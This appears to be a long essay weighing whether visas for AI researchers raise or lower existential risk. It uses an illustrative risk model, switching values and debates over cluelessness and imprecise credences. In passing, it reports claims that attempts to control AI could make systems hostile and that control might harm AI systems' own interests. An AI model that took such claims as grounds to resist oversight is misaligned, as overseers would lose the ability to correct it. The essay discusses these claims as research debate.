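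American suspicion has also grown. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to bar all Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, where about 3,200 had received clearance to work in fiscal 2024, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*.

In June the Commerce Department went further, though for a different stated reason. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in America. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that two weeks later the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for one model but did not mention the other. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

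An order like this could particularly harm safety research, because researchers can't test a model they aren't allowed to use. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* favours checking the people who would have access to sensitive systems over excluding foreigners as a group. Such checks could also cover native employees, and a company could repeat them over a career as long as Ding's.

### What lobbying on migration can cost

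A visa policy and a campaign for that policy have different effects. If a government has already decided to issue more visas, nobody needs to use up influence persuading it. But a safety organisation or funder that campaigns for more visas uses up influence with politicians whose support it may later need for a law on AI.

One participant in *Immigration policy that could slow AI* warned that campaigning to restrict skilled migration would use up political capital and could damage the credibility of AI safety among Democrats. Campaigning for more visas could do similar damage among Republicans who oppose immigration. If voters and politicians come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may reject safety rules it would otherwise have supported.

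A migration campaign can easily affect existential risk more by making another law less likely to pass than through the visas themselves. Suppose a law with support from both parties would lower existential risk by 50 basis points, and the campaign makes it 2 percentage points less likely to pass. The campaign then raises risk by 1 basis point. If it also makes the broad migration policy 5 percentage points more likely, and that policy changes risk by 4 basis points, the effect through the visas is only 0.2 basis points. This effect is small because a campaign rarely changes a policy's probability by much.

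Higher immigration might also produce a backlash that brings a different government to power. By the earlier figures, a government that spends six more months of its lead on safety lowers risk by 24 basis points. A backlash would therefore add 4 basis points of risk if it made such a government about 17 percentage points less likely to be in office at the critical time. An extra 10,000 skilled visas could hardly do that, although a very large and unpopular programme might.

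It is also hard to predict which party would be more careful. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers to AI, then used export controls to take two of the most capable models away from their users. Its position on migration has also changed. Graham (2026) reports in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the administration promised in an August 2026 strategy to attract the best foreign scientists in fields important to national security, a year after it said in another official strategy that global talent "undercuts American workers".

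Sceptics reply, with good reason, that a few AI safety advocates can't affect migration policy because so many groups already fight bitterly over it. The Institute for Progress has urged the government to attract "superstar AI talent", the libertarian Cato Institute recommends more immigration as an easy way to strengthen American AI, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that immigrant entrepreneurs will be critical to American defence. Business groups and states are already fighting the H-1B fee in court. A small new group probably wouldn't change the number of visas or the result of an election.

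A crowded dispute reduces a group's influence much more than it reduces the risk to its reputation. Politicians can remember which side an organisation took even if its support didn't change the vote. So for a safety organisation with good relations in both parties, the likely loss of trust is a stronger reason to stay out of a general campaign on migration than any estimate of the visas' effects.

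## Add the effects up and find what flips the sign

A migration policy changes the speed of AI development, the gap between countries and the amount of safety research. To judge the policy, one has to add these effects up. In the illustrative example, the sum is:

change in existential risk = 4t − r × l − q

The result is in basis points, and a negative result means that the policy lowers risk. The letters have these meanings:

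- **t** is how many months sooner very capable AI arrives. Each month adds 4 basis points, which is the lost preparation minus the background danger avoided.
- **l** is how many months the policy adds to America's lead.
- **r** is how many basis points of risk each extra month of lead removes.
- **q** is how many basis points the extra safety research removes.

For the broad policy, I assume t = 0.5, l = 0.5 and q = 1. The value of t means American AI arrives half a month sooner, which is between the earlier estimates of a week and a month. If China's pace stays the same, the lead also grows by half a month. The value of q is roughly half that for a full month's worth of extra researchers with a tenth of them working on safety. The sum is then 2 − 0.5r − 1, or 1 − 0.5r.

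The targeted policy gives visas only to safety researchers. Suppose it brings in as many of them as the broad policy does, so q is again 1. Some safety work also makes AI products more useful, so t and l are each 0.1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.1r − 1, or −0.6 − 0.1r.

| Risk removed per extra month of lead (r) | Broad policy | Targeted policy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0 |
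| 5 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0 |

The broad policy raises risk if r is below 2 and lowers it if r is above 2. The two policies are equally good at r = 4, where each lowers risk by 1 basis point, and above that the broad policy is better.

Using the earlier figures, and assuming the longer lead adds no danger, r is 2 if the government uses half of each extra month for safety work and 4 if it uses the whole month. It exceeds 4 only if the government also uses some of its existing lead for safety work. It is negative if the danger from alarming a rival outweighs the benefit. At r = −3, the broad policy raises risk by 2.5 basis points, while the targeted policy still lowers it by 0.3.

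The broad policy amounts to the targeted policy plus many capabilities researchers. The capabilities researchers bring very capable AI 0.4 months sooner and lengthen the lead by 0.4 months, so they lower risk only if a month of lead removes more than the 4 basis points that a month of speed adds. The broad policy breaks even at r = 2 because its safety researchers offset half the harm from speed. A government that could admit the safety researchers alone should not count their work as a reason to admit everyone else.

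### Finding the assumption that decides the result

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, tells officials to calculate switching values to find out which assumption matters most. A switching value is the figure an assumption would have to reach for a proposal to stop being worthwhile, or for another option to overtake it.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with benefits of £3,540,000, running costs of £958,000 and an initial investment of £2,000,000. Setting the net value to zero and solving for the investment gives £2,582,000, so the investment could overrun by 29 percent before the project lost money. Equipment costs could rise by 40 percent and still leave a net value of £432,000, and would have to rise by about 155 percent to bring it to zero. An official with a week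 to check the figures should therefore spend that week checking the investment estimate.

The same method works for the illustrative policies. Starting from r = 3 and changing one assumption at a time, the signs change at these values:

| Assumption | Broad policy: assumed | Broad policy: sign changes at | Targeted policy: assumed | Targeted policy: sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months sooner (t) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
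| Extra months of lead (l) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Risk removed per month of lead (r) | 3 | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Benefit of safety research (q) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

All of the broad policy's assumptions are fairly close to their switching values, but they are not equally worrying. If each newcomer contributes only half as much as assumed, t, l and q all halve, so the result halves too and keeps its sign. The dispute over whether the policy brings AI forward by a week or a month therefore matters a lot for the size of the effect but little for its sign.

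The ratio of l to t affects the sign. Because Chinese companies learn from American models, the lead may grow by less than AI speeds up. If the broad policy added just a quarter of a month to the lead, it would lower risk only if r were above 4.

The value of r is the weakest point. The earlier examples of what a government might do with a longer lead imply values from −3 to 6, and no study has narrowed that range. Anyone who argues for or against the broad policy is largely arguing about r, whether or not they mention it.

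Changing one assumption at a time can also mislead, because several assumptions may depend on the same fact. Suppose a month of preparation lowers risk by 10 basis points instead of 5. Arriving a month sooner then adds 9 basis points instead of 4, after subtracting 1 basis point of background danger. If nothing else changes, the broad policy's result at r = 3 goes from −0.5 to +2, so the policy looks harmful.

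But if preparation is worth more, so are safety research and a month of lead spent on safety. Suppose r was 3 because the government would spend the whole extra month on safety, which removes 4 basis points, but would also alarm a rival, which adds 1. That month now removes 9, so r is 8, and q doubles to 2. The full sum is 4.5 − 4 − 2 = −1.5, so the change makes the policy look better, though it seemed to count against it.

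Whether the targeted policy raises or lowers risk depends much more on q than on r. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures increase existential risk, which would make q negative. They assume that AI systems will inevitably fail at some point, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If q is −1 and r is 3, the targeted policy would raise risk by 1.1 basis points.

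Their conclusion follows fairly directly from those assumptions and depends mostly on the first. If safety research has a reasonable chance of preventing the failure altogether, it does more than delay it, and q can be positive. Cappelen and colleagues consider this kind of optimism and think it faces serious obstacles, which is a weaker claim than saying that failure is inevitable.

### Acting on a single best guess

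A person with precise credences can choose a policy without knowing r. Each extra unit of r changes the result by the same amount, so only the credence-weighted average of r matters. If that average is above 2, the broad policy is better than no change, and if it is above 4, the broad policy is also better than the targeted one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 75 percent chance that r is 1 and a 25 percent chance that it is 6. The average is 2.25, so the broad policy lowers expected risk by 0.125 basis points, even though it will probably raise risk. This person would choose the broad policy over no change, but would prefer the targeted policy to both because it lowers expected risk by 0.825 basis points.

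The same rule applies when the odds are almost even. With a 51 percent credence that r is 3 and a 49 percent credence that it is 1, the broad policy lowers extinction risk by a hundredth of a basis point in expectation, which is equivalent to 8,000 fewer expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. A person with these credences supports the broad policy if the only alternative is no change.

Gregory Lewis defends this approach in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023). He argues that people should act on the balance of probabilities, because withholding judgement does worse if their guesses are even slightly better than chance. His evidence comes from political forecasting. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10 percent chance that before 2019 another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro. No country scheduled one.

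One correct guess proves little, so Lewis also reports his average error on the Brier scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. He scored about 0.23, mostly on subjects he knew very little about. The median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions.

Unlike people guessing at r, political forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and they can often start from how frequently similar events have happened. Lewis replies that they still have to extrapolate. When newspapers report that an official's job is in danger, no table of past cases shows how much to raise the estimated chance that the official will leave, but forecasters usually become more accurate by raising it.

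This is a good reason to expect an informed guess about r to beat a coin toss. It is much weaker support for a decision that depends on the difference between 51 and 49 percent, because nobody has checked a forecast of how a government uses a lead in very advanced AI. Lewis calls such credences fragile, meaning he would expect them to change if he thought about the question longer. He wants people to study these questions before they act, when they have time.

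### When near-even odds are good enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks his own odds of doing good are close to even. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined AI safety project was 60 percent likely to help or more like 51 percent. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

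Karnofsky thinks people always overestimate how reliably good their work is, and that further reflection pushes the odds closer to even. Research on making AI follow its developers' intentions might draw people away from a better approach, give the world false confidence, or help a small group seize power. He still calls AI safety a great cause and says he is excited to work in it. He accepts that odds of 60 percent may be reasonable for someone with a narrower aim.

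Karnofsky's odds cover the effects on everyone who will ever live. Part of his doubt is about whether a future under human control would be better than one shaped by AI. Someone can share that doubt and still feel fairly sure that a given project makes an AI takeover less likely, so we can't simply reuse his figure as the odds that a visa policy lowers existential risk.

On 19 June 2026 Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quoted Karnofsky's answer and set out the dangers he takes seriously himself. Several of them could directly raise the chance of a catastrophe:

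- Bad regulation could make AI more dangerous, and some policies could make war between great powers more likely.
- Activists could turn people against the cause.
- Weak or misleading safety work could reassure people who ought to be worried.
- As the field grows and becomes respectable, its members could become less honest and think less clearly.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make those systems hostile.
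- Safety work could speed up AI, and people concerned about safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Schmied adds that a takeover by a few humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and that AI systems might have interests of their own, which attempts to control them would harm. He thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that AI safety efforts have done more good than harm so far, but says a new argument could easily change his mind.

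Schmied's 60 percent and Karnofsky's near-even odds are closer than they seem, because Schmied is judging a whole field and Karnofsky is judging one person's choices. Karnofsky agrees that doubling all safety work would probably have better odds than 51 to 49, since different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 projects has a 51 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 percent chance of doing one unit of harm, independently of the others. The chance that they do more good than harm in total is about 73 percent, and with 10,000 projects it rises to about 98 percent.

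This protection doesn't apply to a visa policy. The 1,000 researchers it admits may work on different things, but their effect through the race depends on how the same government uses the same lead, so r has the same value for all of them.

Near-even odds can still justify a single bet. Suppose a programme has a 51 percent chance of lowering existential risk by 50 basis points and a 49 percent chance of raising it by 50. In expectation, it lowers risk by 1 basis point, or 800,000 fewer expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. Wiblin noted that most safety work will probably make no difference. If the programme had no effect nine times out of ten, its expected benefit would fall to a tenth but stay positive.

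A small error in either the harm or the chance of success can reverse the verdict, though. If the possible harm is 55 basis points instead of 50, the programme raises risk by about 1.5 basis points in expectation. At a 51 percent chance of success, a harm only about 4 percent larger than the benefit cancels the expected gain. Even if the harm is 50 basis points, someone whose optimism has raised their credence in success from 49 to 51 percent will support a programme that raises risk by 1 basis point in expectation. Larger stakes solve neither problem, because they increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

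An organisation that could lower risk by 2 basis points through a more reliable project shouldn't choose this programme, however much is at stake. Likewise, the broad policy shouldn't be chosen when the targeted policy is available and r is below 4.

### When each new argument reverses the last

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it. He imagines a hiker working out how much water to carry when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. Her calculations about weight no longer matter, because she may be walking in the wrong direction.

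Sometimes one crucial consideration follows another, and each reverses the conclusion. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules:

1. It could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy, so we should fund it.
2. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not.
3. Somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there before irresponsible ones, so we should fund it.
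4. The responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so we should not.
5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins. A project that begins earlier starts from less knowledge and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare, so we should fund it now.
6. Superintelligence could protect us from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so superintelligence should come first and we should oppose the funding.
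7. Opposing it would anger scientists whose cooperation could do more good than a small cut in funding, so we should not oppose it.

Bostrom sees no reason to think that the seventh argument is the last. He suspects such reversals are rarer in private life because billions of people have already tried to live well and seen what works.

Most of these arguments also apply to visas for AI researchers. The third is the case for keeping the lead, and the fourth is the case against speed. The fifth resembles the view that companies prepare only when powerful systems frighten them, and the seventh is a warning about losing political goodwill. In 2014, Bostrom's best guesses were that slower progress in AI would be good and that the leading project should be years ahead of its nearest rival. The broad policy helps with one of these aims and hinders the other.

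The illustrative numbers show the same pattern. If r is 3 and we count only speed, the broad policy raises risk by 2 basis points. Adding the longer lead reduces this to +0.5, and adding safety research makes it −0.5. The earlier espionage example, in which theft shortens the expected lead by 0.2 months, adds 0.6, bringing the total to +0.1.

Yet the last argument in such a series doesn't deserve more weight because it came last. The effects add up to the same total in any order, although the sign may change at different points along the way. Someone who lets each new argument replace the earlier ones, instead of giving each its own weight in the sum, will keep changing sides. Bostrom advises people to change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require, because they know that other such arguments have come along before. The sum still leaves out any effect that nobody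 has thought of.

### Mistakes that can change the sign

These results are so close to zero that an easy mistake, such as counting one effect twice, can flip their sign. If America uses its extra half month of lead for safety, very capable AI arrives about half a month later than it otherwise would have. The illustrative sum already includes this delay in r × l. An analyst who also lowers t from 0.5 to zero because of the delay counts it twice and makes the broad policy look 2 basis points better than it is.

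Leaving effects out is just as easy. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* (saulius, 2019) is a general checklist based on the weaknesses of his own estimate of corporate campaigns. It begins with costs that a project imposes on others, such as government spending that follows a charity's purchase of a vaccine. Similarly, new AI researchers slow down their colleagues when they use chips those colleagues needed. If we count the newcomers' output but ignore their colleagues' loss, we will overstate t, and probably l and q as well.

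Analysts also tend to stop once they like the answer. In the example with r = 3, a supporter of the broad policy might keep adding effects until safety research brings the total to −0.5, and then publish. An opponent might stop one step earlier, at +0.5, or continue until espionage makes the total positive again. Each figure they use could be reasonable. Choosing which effects to include before calculating any totals would make this less likely, whether deliberate or accidental.

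HM Treasury requires officials to correct for optimism by raising their estimates of costs and delays and lowering their estimates of benefits. Officials should base the size of the correction on how wrong earlier forecasts for similar projects were. Forecasts of a policy's effect on existential risk have no such record, so an analyst can know that a correction is needed but not how large it should be.

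Schmied's earlier post, *A simple argument for trying less hard*, argues that people who push hardest towards a goal are the most likely to distort the evidence to fit it. He concludes that anyone unsure whether their impact is good or bad has a reason to push less hard. A reader answered that a group can reach the truth even if its members are biased, much as a court can when the prosecutor and defence lawyer argue for conclusions fixed in advance. Schmied doubted that this works for the long-term future, because nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on it.

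Most groups that debate skilled migration argue about wages, growth or national power, and few have a reason to find out what r is.

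## Check whether the sign survives a range of reasonable beliefs

Whether the broad policy comes out ahead depends mostly on r, the number of basis points of existential risk that each extra month of American lead removes. The policy's sign changes when r is 2, and people with the same evidence can put r above or below that. A government can still ask whether a policy comes out ahead on every reasonable estimate.

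### Credences that cover a range

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credence that a randomly drawn ball is red should be one third, but for black the evidence fits any figure from zero to two thirds. Treating black and yellow as equally likely would give one third for black too. Some philosophers think that choice assumes more than anyone knows about the urn, and they would keep the whole range instead.

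A person who gives an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one has imprecise credences, and the set of all the probability assignments they consider reasonable is their representor. Expected value then becomes a range too. If the probability of red is one third and the probability of black is anywhere from zero to two thirds, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth about $33, and the same bet on black is worth between $0 and about $67. Under the maximality rule, a person prefers one bet to another only if its expected value is higher on every assignment in their representor, so this person prefers neither bet to the other.

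*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) argues that our evidence about the long-run effects of our actions is often too patchy and contradictory to justify a single probability assignment. The evidence about r fits that description fairly well. It consists of a few historical cases, some models with conflicting results, and the recent record of one administration.

Suppose, for the illustrative policies, that the reasonable assignments put the average value of r anywhere from 1 to 5. This is narrower than the range from −3 to 6 in the earlier examples because those were possible values of r and these are averages. Even odds of −3 and 5, for instance, give an average of 1. If nothing else in the model varies, the change in risk in basis points is:

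- **Broad policy:** 1 − 0.5r, which runs from +0.5 to −1.5
- **Targeted policy:** −0.6 − 0.1r, which runs from −0.7 to −1.1
- **No change:** always 0

### Why a certain sign does not settle the choice

| Comparison | Difference in risk at r = 1 | Difference in risk at r = 5 | Verdict of the maximality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy against no change | +0.5 | −1.5 | Neither is preferable |
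| Targeted policy against no change | −0.7 | −1.1 | Targeted policy is preferable |
| Broad policy against targeted policy | +1.2 | −0.4 | Neither is preferable |

The last row shows that a policy whose sign is certain need not be preferable to one whose sign is in doubt. The targeted policy lowers risk on every assignment and the broad policy doesn't, but at r = 5 the broad policy lowers risk by 0.4 basis points more. If the catastrophe is extinction, that difference is about 320,000 fewer expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

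The targeted policy cannot be worse than the broad policy on every assignment either. If it were, the broad policy would lower risk by more than 0.7 basis points even at r = 1, and the sign of the broad policy's effect would be certain.

We have to compare policies on each assignment separately, because their ranges can overlap even when one policy is better on every assignment. Suppose the government added safety funding to the broad policy, and the funding lowered risk by another 0.1 basis points. The new range would be +0.4 to −1.6, almost the same as the old one, but the new version would be better at every value of r.

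The targeted policy's sign is also certain only because q, the benefit of the extra safety research, is fixed at 1. If Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument is right, q is negative. For someone who thinks q is either 1 or −1, the targeted policy raises risk on any assignment in their representor with an average r of 1 and more than a 35 percent credence that q is −1. A person who takes the argument very seriously may therefore be unable to rank any of the three options.

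The maximality rule can also go wrong when someone makes several choices separately, as Mogensen acknowledges in discussing a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a person's credence in some claim runs from 10 to 80 percent. One bet wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet has a negative expected value at some credences in that range, so the rule allows the person to refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

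A government could make the same mistake with visas. Suppose it is also considering a safety review that would delay American AI by half a month and shorten the lead by the same amount. The review changes risk by −2 + 0.5r basis points, which ranges from −1.5 to +0.5. The review and the broad policy each have an uncertain sign on their own. Together they lower risk by 1 basis point whatever r is, because their effects on speed and on the lead cancel out and only the extra safety research remains.

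### Mogensen's argument about two charities

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice that looks easy, between the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation, the bed-net charity in Greaves's example. Make-A-Wish spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation needed between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good as preventing a young child's death. For the price of one wish, it could do that between two and ten times.

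Even so, Mogensen argues that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the bed nets. His argument has four premises:

1. Differences in expected value between acts come almost entirely from their possible effects on the long-run future.
2. Our evidence about those effects doesn't justify a single probability assignment, so a rational person may respond with a representor.
3. The maximality rule is plausible enough that we should not draw conclusions that conflict with it.
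4. For these two charities, a rational person's representor contains at least one assignment on which Make-A-Wish does more good in expectation.

Mogensen supports the first premise with Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Reducing malaria affects population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, so it presumably changes the risk of extinction a little. Even a tiny change could outweigh the lives the nets save directly.

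The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because nobody has a good rule for how wide a representor should be. The philosopher Roger White formulated one candidate, that it should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce found a counterexample, in which a coin comes from an urn where every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The coin's chance of landing on a given side could be almost anything, but one's credence that it will do so should be exactly one half.

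The quantity r could take many values, but that alone doesn't mean each value is the average of r under some credence function in the representor. However, r lacks the symmetry that fixes the credence for Joyce's coin.

Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the fourth premise. He relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share, and says that those who deny it should carry the burden of proof. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of effective altruists are right, but he knows of no way to defend them that takes the long run seriously without understating how uncertain we are.

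For the broad policy, the corresponding premise relies less on intuition. If a longer lead adds no danger of its own, the policy raises risk when the government spends, on average, less than half of each extra month on safety. The Trump administration's record makes a low share reasonable, but a high share is also reasonable because a more careful administration might follow.

Adding an option can rule out others. Suppose that on one assignment of probabilities, bed nets do harm because they increase the population. Mogensen points out that a family planning charity would then presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. But bed nets might do harm in several ways, and the best alternative might be a different charity in each case. The maximality rule excludes Make-A-Wish only if a single alternative is better on every assignment.

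If the government can choose only between the broad policy and no change, maximality allows either. Adding the targeted policy rules out no change, because the targeted policy is better on every assignment. The broad policy remains permissible, even though it is worse than no change on some assignments. This odd result is a reason to treat maximality as a minimum test that leaves some of the choice open.

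### Whether the reply about AI safety covers migration

Strong longtermism is the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do the most good in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend it against the objection that a reasonable representor would always contain some assignment on which such options do little good. Their estimate for AI safety multiplies the expected number of future people by the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and then by the share of that chance that $1 billion of careful spending would remove. Even with a restricted figure for the future population, they get a large benefit:

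- **Their cautious figures:** 100 trillion people × 0.1% × 1% = 1 billion lives, or 100 lives per $100
- **Extremely pessimistic figures:** 100 trillion people × 0.001% × 0.001% = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100

Mogensen quotes GiveWell's estimate that bed nets save a young child's life for about $4,500, so $100 spent on them saves about 0.02 lives. On the pessimistic figures, the nets do more good than work on AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination of figures unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable representor (the set of probability assignments that represents someone's beliefs) contains an assignment on which work on AI risk saves so few lives, though they grant that this is less clear than the claim about a single set of credences.

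Their reply shows that the benefit is unlikely to be tiny. It gives much less reason to think there is a benefit rather than a harm, because they assume in both lines of the sum that the spending removes some risk. They defend this assumption only by saying it would be too pessimistic to insist that funding AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is fairly persuasive for money that pays people to make AI safer, since those people can look for mistakes and change course.

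The broad policy has no such aim. Most of the people it admits would do capabilities research, and it lowers risk only if a government that has promised nothing uses a longer lead well. Someone could think the policy harmful without assuming extreme figures. At r = 1, the government spends a quarter of each extra month on safety, which is not an absurd forecast. To extend the reply to this policy, Greaves and MacAskill would need evidence that rules out every average below 2. A larger estimate of the future population wouldn't help, because it raises the stakes equally on both sides.

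Their reply does support the targeted policy, which works mainly by adding safety research. Anyone who agrees that such research probably does more good than harm has a reason to exclude low values of q from the representor. But they must still show that the benefit is large enough, because at r = 1 the policy raises risk if q averages less than 0.3.

### Aiming at the long term does not remove the problem

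Greaves has suggested responding to complex cluelessness by choosing projects for their long-run effects from the start, such as work to prevent extinction. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that this can make matters worse. He first distinguishes two kinds of causal link. A link is sensitive if small changes in the surrounding conditions would break it, and insensitive if they would not. The link between pressing a switch and a lamp turning on is insensitive, because it holds whatever the weather. The link between helping an old lady across the road and a particular child's birth is sensitive, because it holds only if countless other events also happen as they did.

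Simple cluelessness usually comes from sensitive links. Friederich thinks it arbitrary to hold the helper responsible for the child's birth, since thousands of other small events contributed just as much. Complex cluelessness usually comes from several insensitive links with opposing effects. Each is predictable enough to give a real reason for or against the act, but their combined effect is very hard to estimate.

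One exception is someone at a fork in the road who has no idea which way leads to the harbour. They face simple cluelessness, even though small changes in circumstances wouldn't alter which road gets them to their boat.

Migration fits the complex pattern, because its effects on speed and on the lead are both fairly insensitive.

Friederich thinks people who aim at near-term good can deal with this problem by studying side effects that occur regularly. GiveWell, for example, investigated whether free bed nets breed resistant mosquitoes, distort local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. But these checks don't measure the effect on extinction risk, so they don't answer Mogensen.

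For projects aimed at the long term, even that kind of check is often impossible. Friederich's main example is research into cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The research might reduce warming, or it might persuade governments that they can cut emissions less. A small trial would not be a safe way to find out, because the trial itself could make governments less determined to cut emissions.

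He gives similar examples from other areas. Reducing nuclear stockpiles may make a first strike more tempting. Trying to stay ahead of less careful rivals in AI development may bring advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it. This resembles the conflict between speed and the lead in the broad policy.

These examples show that such projects can backfire, but not that it is always impossible to weigh the reasons for and against them. Friederich accepts that someone may tentatively expect one act to have better consequences and still find the comparison very hard. He also allows that there may be ways to reduce existential risk without regrets, although he finds it surprisingly difficult to think of any. Choosing safety researchers' visas for their long-run effects therefore doesn't guarantee a clear sign. Whether the sign is clear depends on the specific ways the visas affect the risk.

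### The dispute over best guesses

Much of this argument is about whether to use a range at all. In August 2026, contributors to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* debated a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, who thinks people have no justified way to rank acts by their total consequences. His main concern is with consequences that nobody has thought of, but his objection to precise numbers applies to r as well. He accepts that anyone can name a number if pressed, but thinks they have no reason to choose it over many others that would reverse the decision.

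Everyday choices also rest on rough guesses, but the exact guess rarely changes the choice. Someone eating a sandwich can't say exactly how likely it is to poison them, but any reasonable estimate is low enough to justify eating it. For the broad policy, however, reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 2.

One compromise is to average over the values of r, giving more weight to the likelier ones. DiGiovanni replies that a precise set of weights is as arbitrary as a precise value of r. Critics answer that the ends of a range are just as arbitrary, and this objection has some force here. If the range for r began at 2.1 instead of 1.9, the rule would rank the broad policy above no change, and nobody can defend either figure to one decimal place. DiGiovanni accepts that the boundary is vague but thinks it still misrepresents the evidence less than a single number does.

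Lewis, who defended acting on the balance of probabilities, objects that a range gives too much power to its most extreme members. Under the maximality rule, a policy can't be recommended if 99 assignments in a representor favour it and one does not. People usually find some assignments more plausible than others, and Lewis thinks it wasteful to ignore those impressions, even when they are vague.

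He also worries that evidence might never narrow the range. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and includes every possible starting view of it in their representor. One such view is equivalent to having already seen a million tosses all land tails. After 100 heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still only about 1 in 10,000 under that view, and even lower under some others. If a representor for r included views like that, no amount of research into how governments behave would settle the sign.

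This is a strong reason to exclude very stubborn views, but it doesn't require anyone to adopt a single number. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish credences that nobody can refute from credences that are reasonable. An official may leave someone's estimate out of the range if that person would ignore a century of evidence about how governments use their leads, even if nobody can refute them.

Other defenders of best guesses say that people often judge well before they can explain how. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. But we can learn over time which mathematicians' intuitions to trust by checking them against later proofs, and we have no comparable test for intuitions about r.

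*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares cluelessness with radical scepticism, the view that we know almost nothing. People can reasonably keep their beliefs without first persuading a sceptic, and the essay advises them to use their best judgement instead of suspending it. That may be sound advice for an individual, but a minister who has to justify visa rules to people with a different best guess needs more than their own judgement. Testing a range of estimates at least shows which ones would change the recommendation.

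In the illustrative example, the two approaches agree more than the argument suggests. Anyone whose best guess for r lies between 1 and 5 prefers the targeted policy to no change, and so does someone who keeps the whole range. The approaches disagree about the broad policy. Someone whose best guess is 3 prefers the targeted policy to the broad one, and someone whose best guess is 4.5 prefers the broad one, while the maximality rule allows either. If the government could not restrict visas to safety researchers, the approaches would disagree about whether to do anything at all.

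### How far usable guesses extend

Even people who reject precise numbers can usually judge some extreme cases. Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) is about where this ability ends. Each station on a railway line stands for a choice, and passengers try to get off before the train reaches a country where people's views about what does the most good are no better justified than the opposite views.

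The early stations are easy for anyone who thinks human extinction would be bad. At the first, passengers only have to refrain from pressing a button that would certainly cause it. At later stations, they have to stop a hostile superintelligence that would probably kill everyone, then bioengineers who might, and then a nuclear first strike on Russia. Further along, they try to persuade the American government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, or to take the danger of nuclear extinction more seriously. Near the end of the line, they try to get more people to work on AI safety.

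With each station in the story, success does less to guarantee a good result. If humanity survived an attempt to wipe it out, it might become more careful, much as small fires can protect a forest from a larger one. This hardly matters when the attacker is a superintelligence, but it matters more when the attack would probably leave survivors. Lobbying may also draw attention away from AI or make a rival government more suspicious. The more experienced traveller gets off before the first realistic choice, but she can't say exactly where the border lies.

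One reader objected that the button is easy to judge only because its description includes the outcome. If the button were merely labelled as causing extinction, we would need to know whether to believe the label. Buhler offered the superintelligence as a case where the outcome is uncertain but still clear enough to act on. The reader thought this example less secure because it works only if we already have some grasp of the long-run effects.

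An illustrative line for migration might start with a visa for one researcher who is known to have found a flaw that would make an AI system kill everyone, and to be able to fix it. This could be followed by visas for safety researchers in general, then visas for all AI researchers, and finally a public campaign for more skilled migration. Almost everyone who wants to prevent extinction would grant the first visa. To support visas for safety researchers in general, they need to believe that safety research usually helps. To support visas for all AI researchers, they also need a view about how a future government will use its lead, and to support the campaign, they also need a view about how voters and rival parties will react.

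## Allow for consequences nobody has thought of

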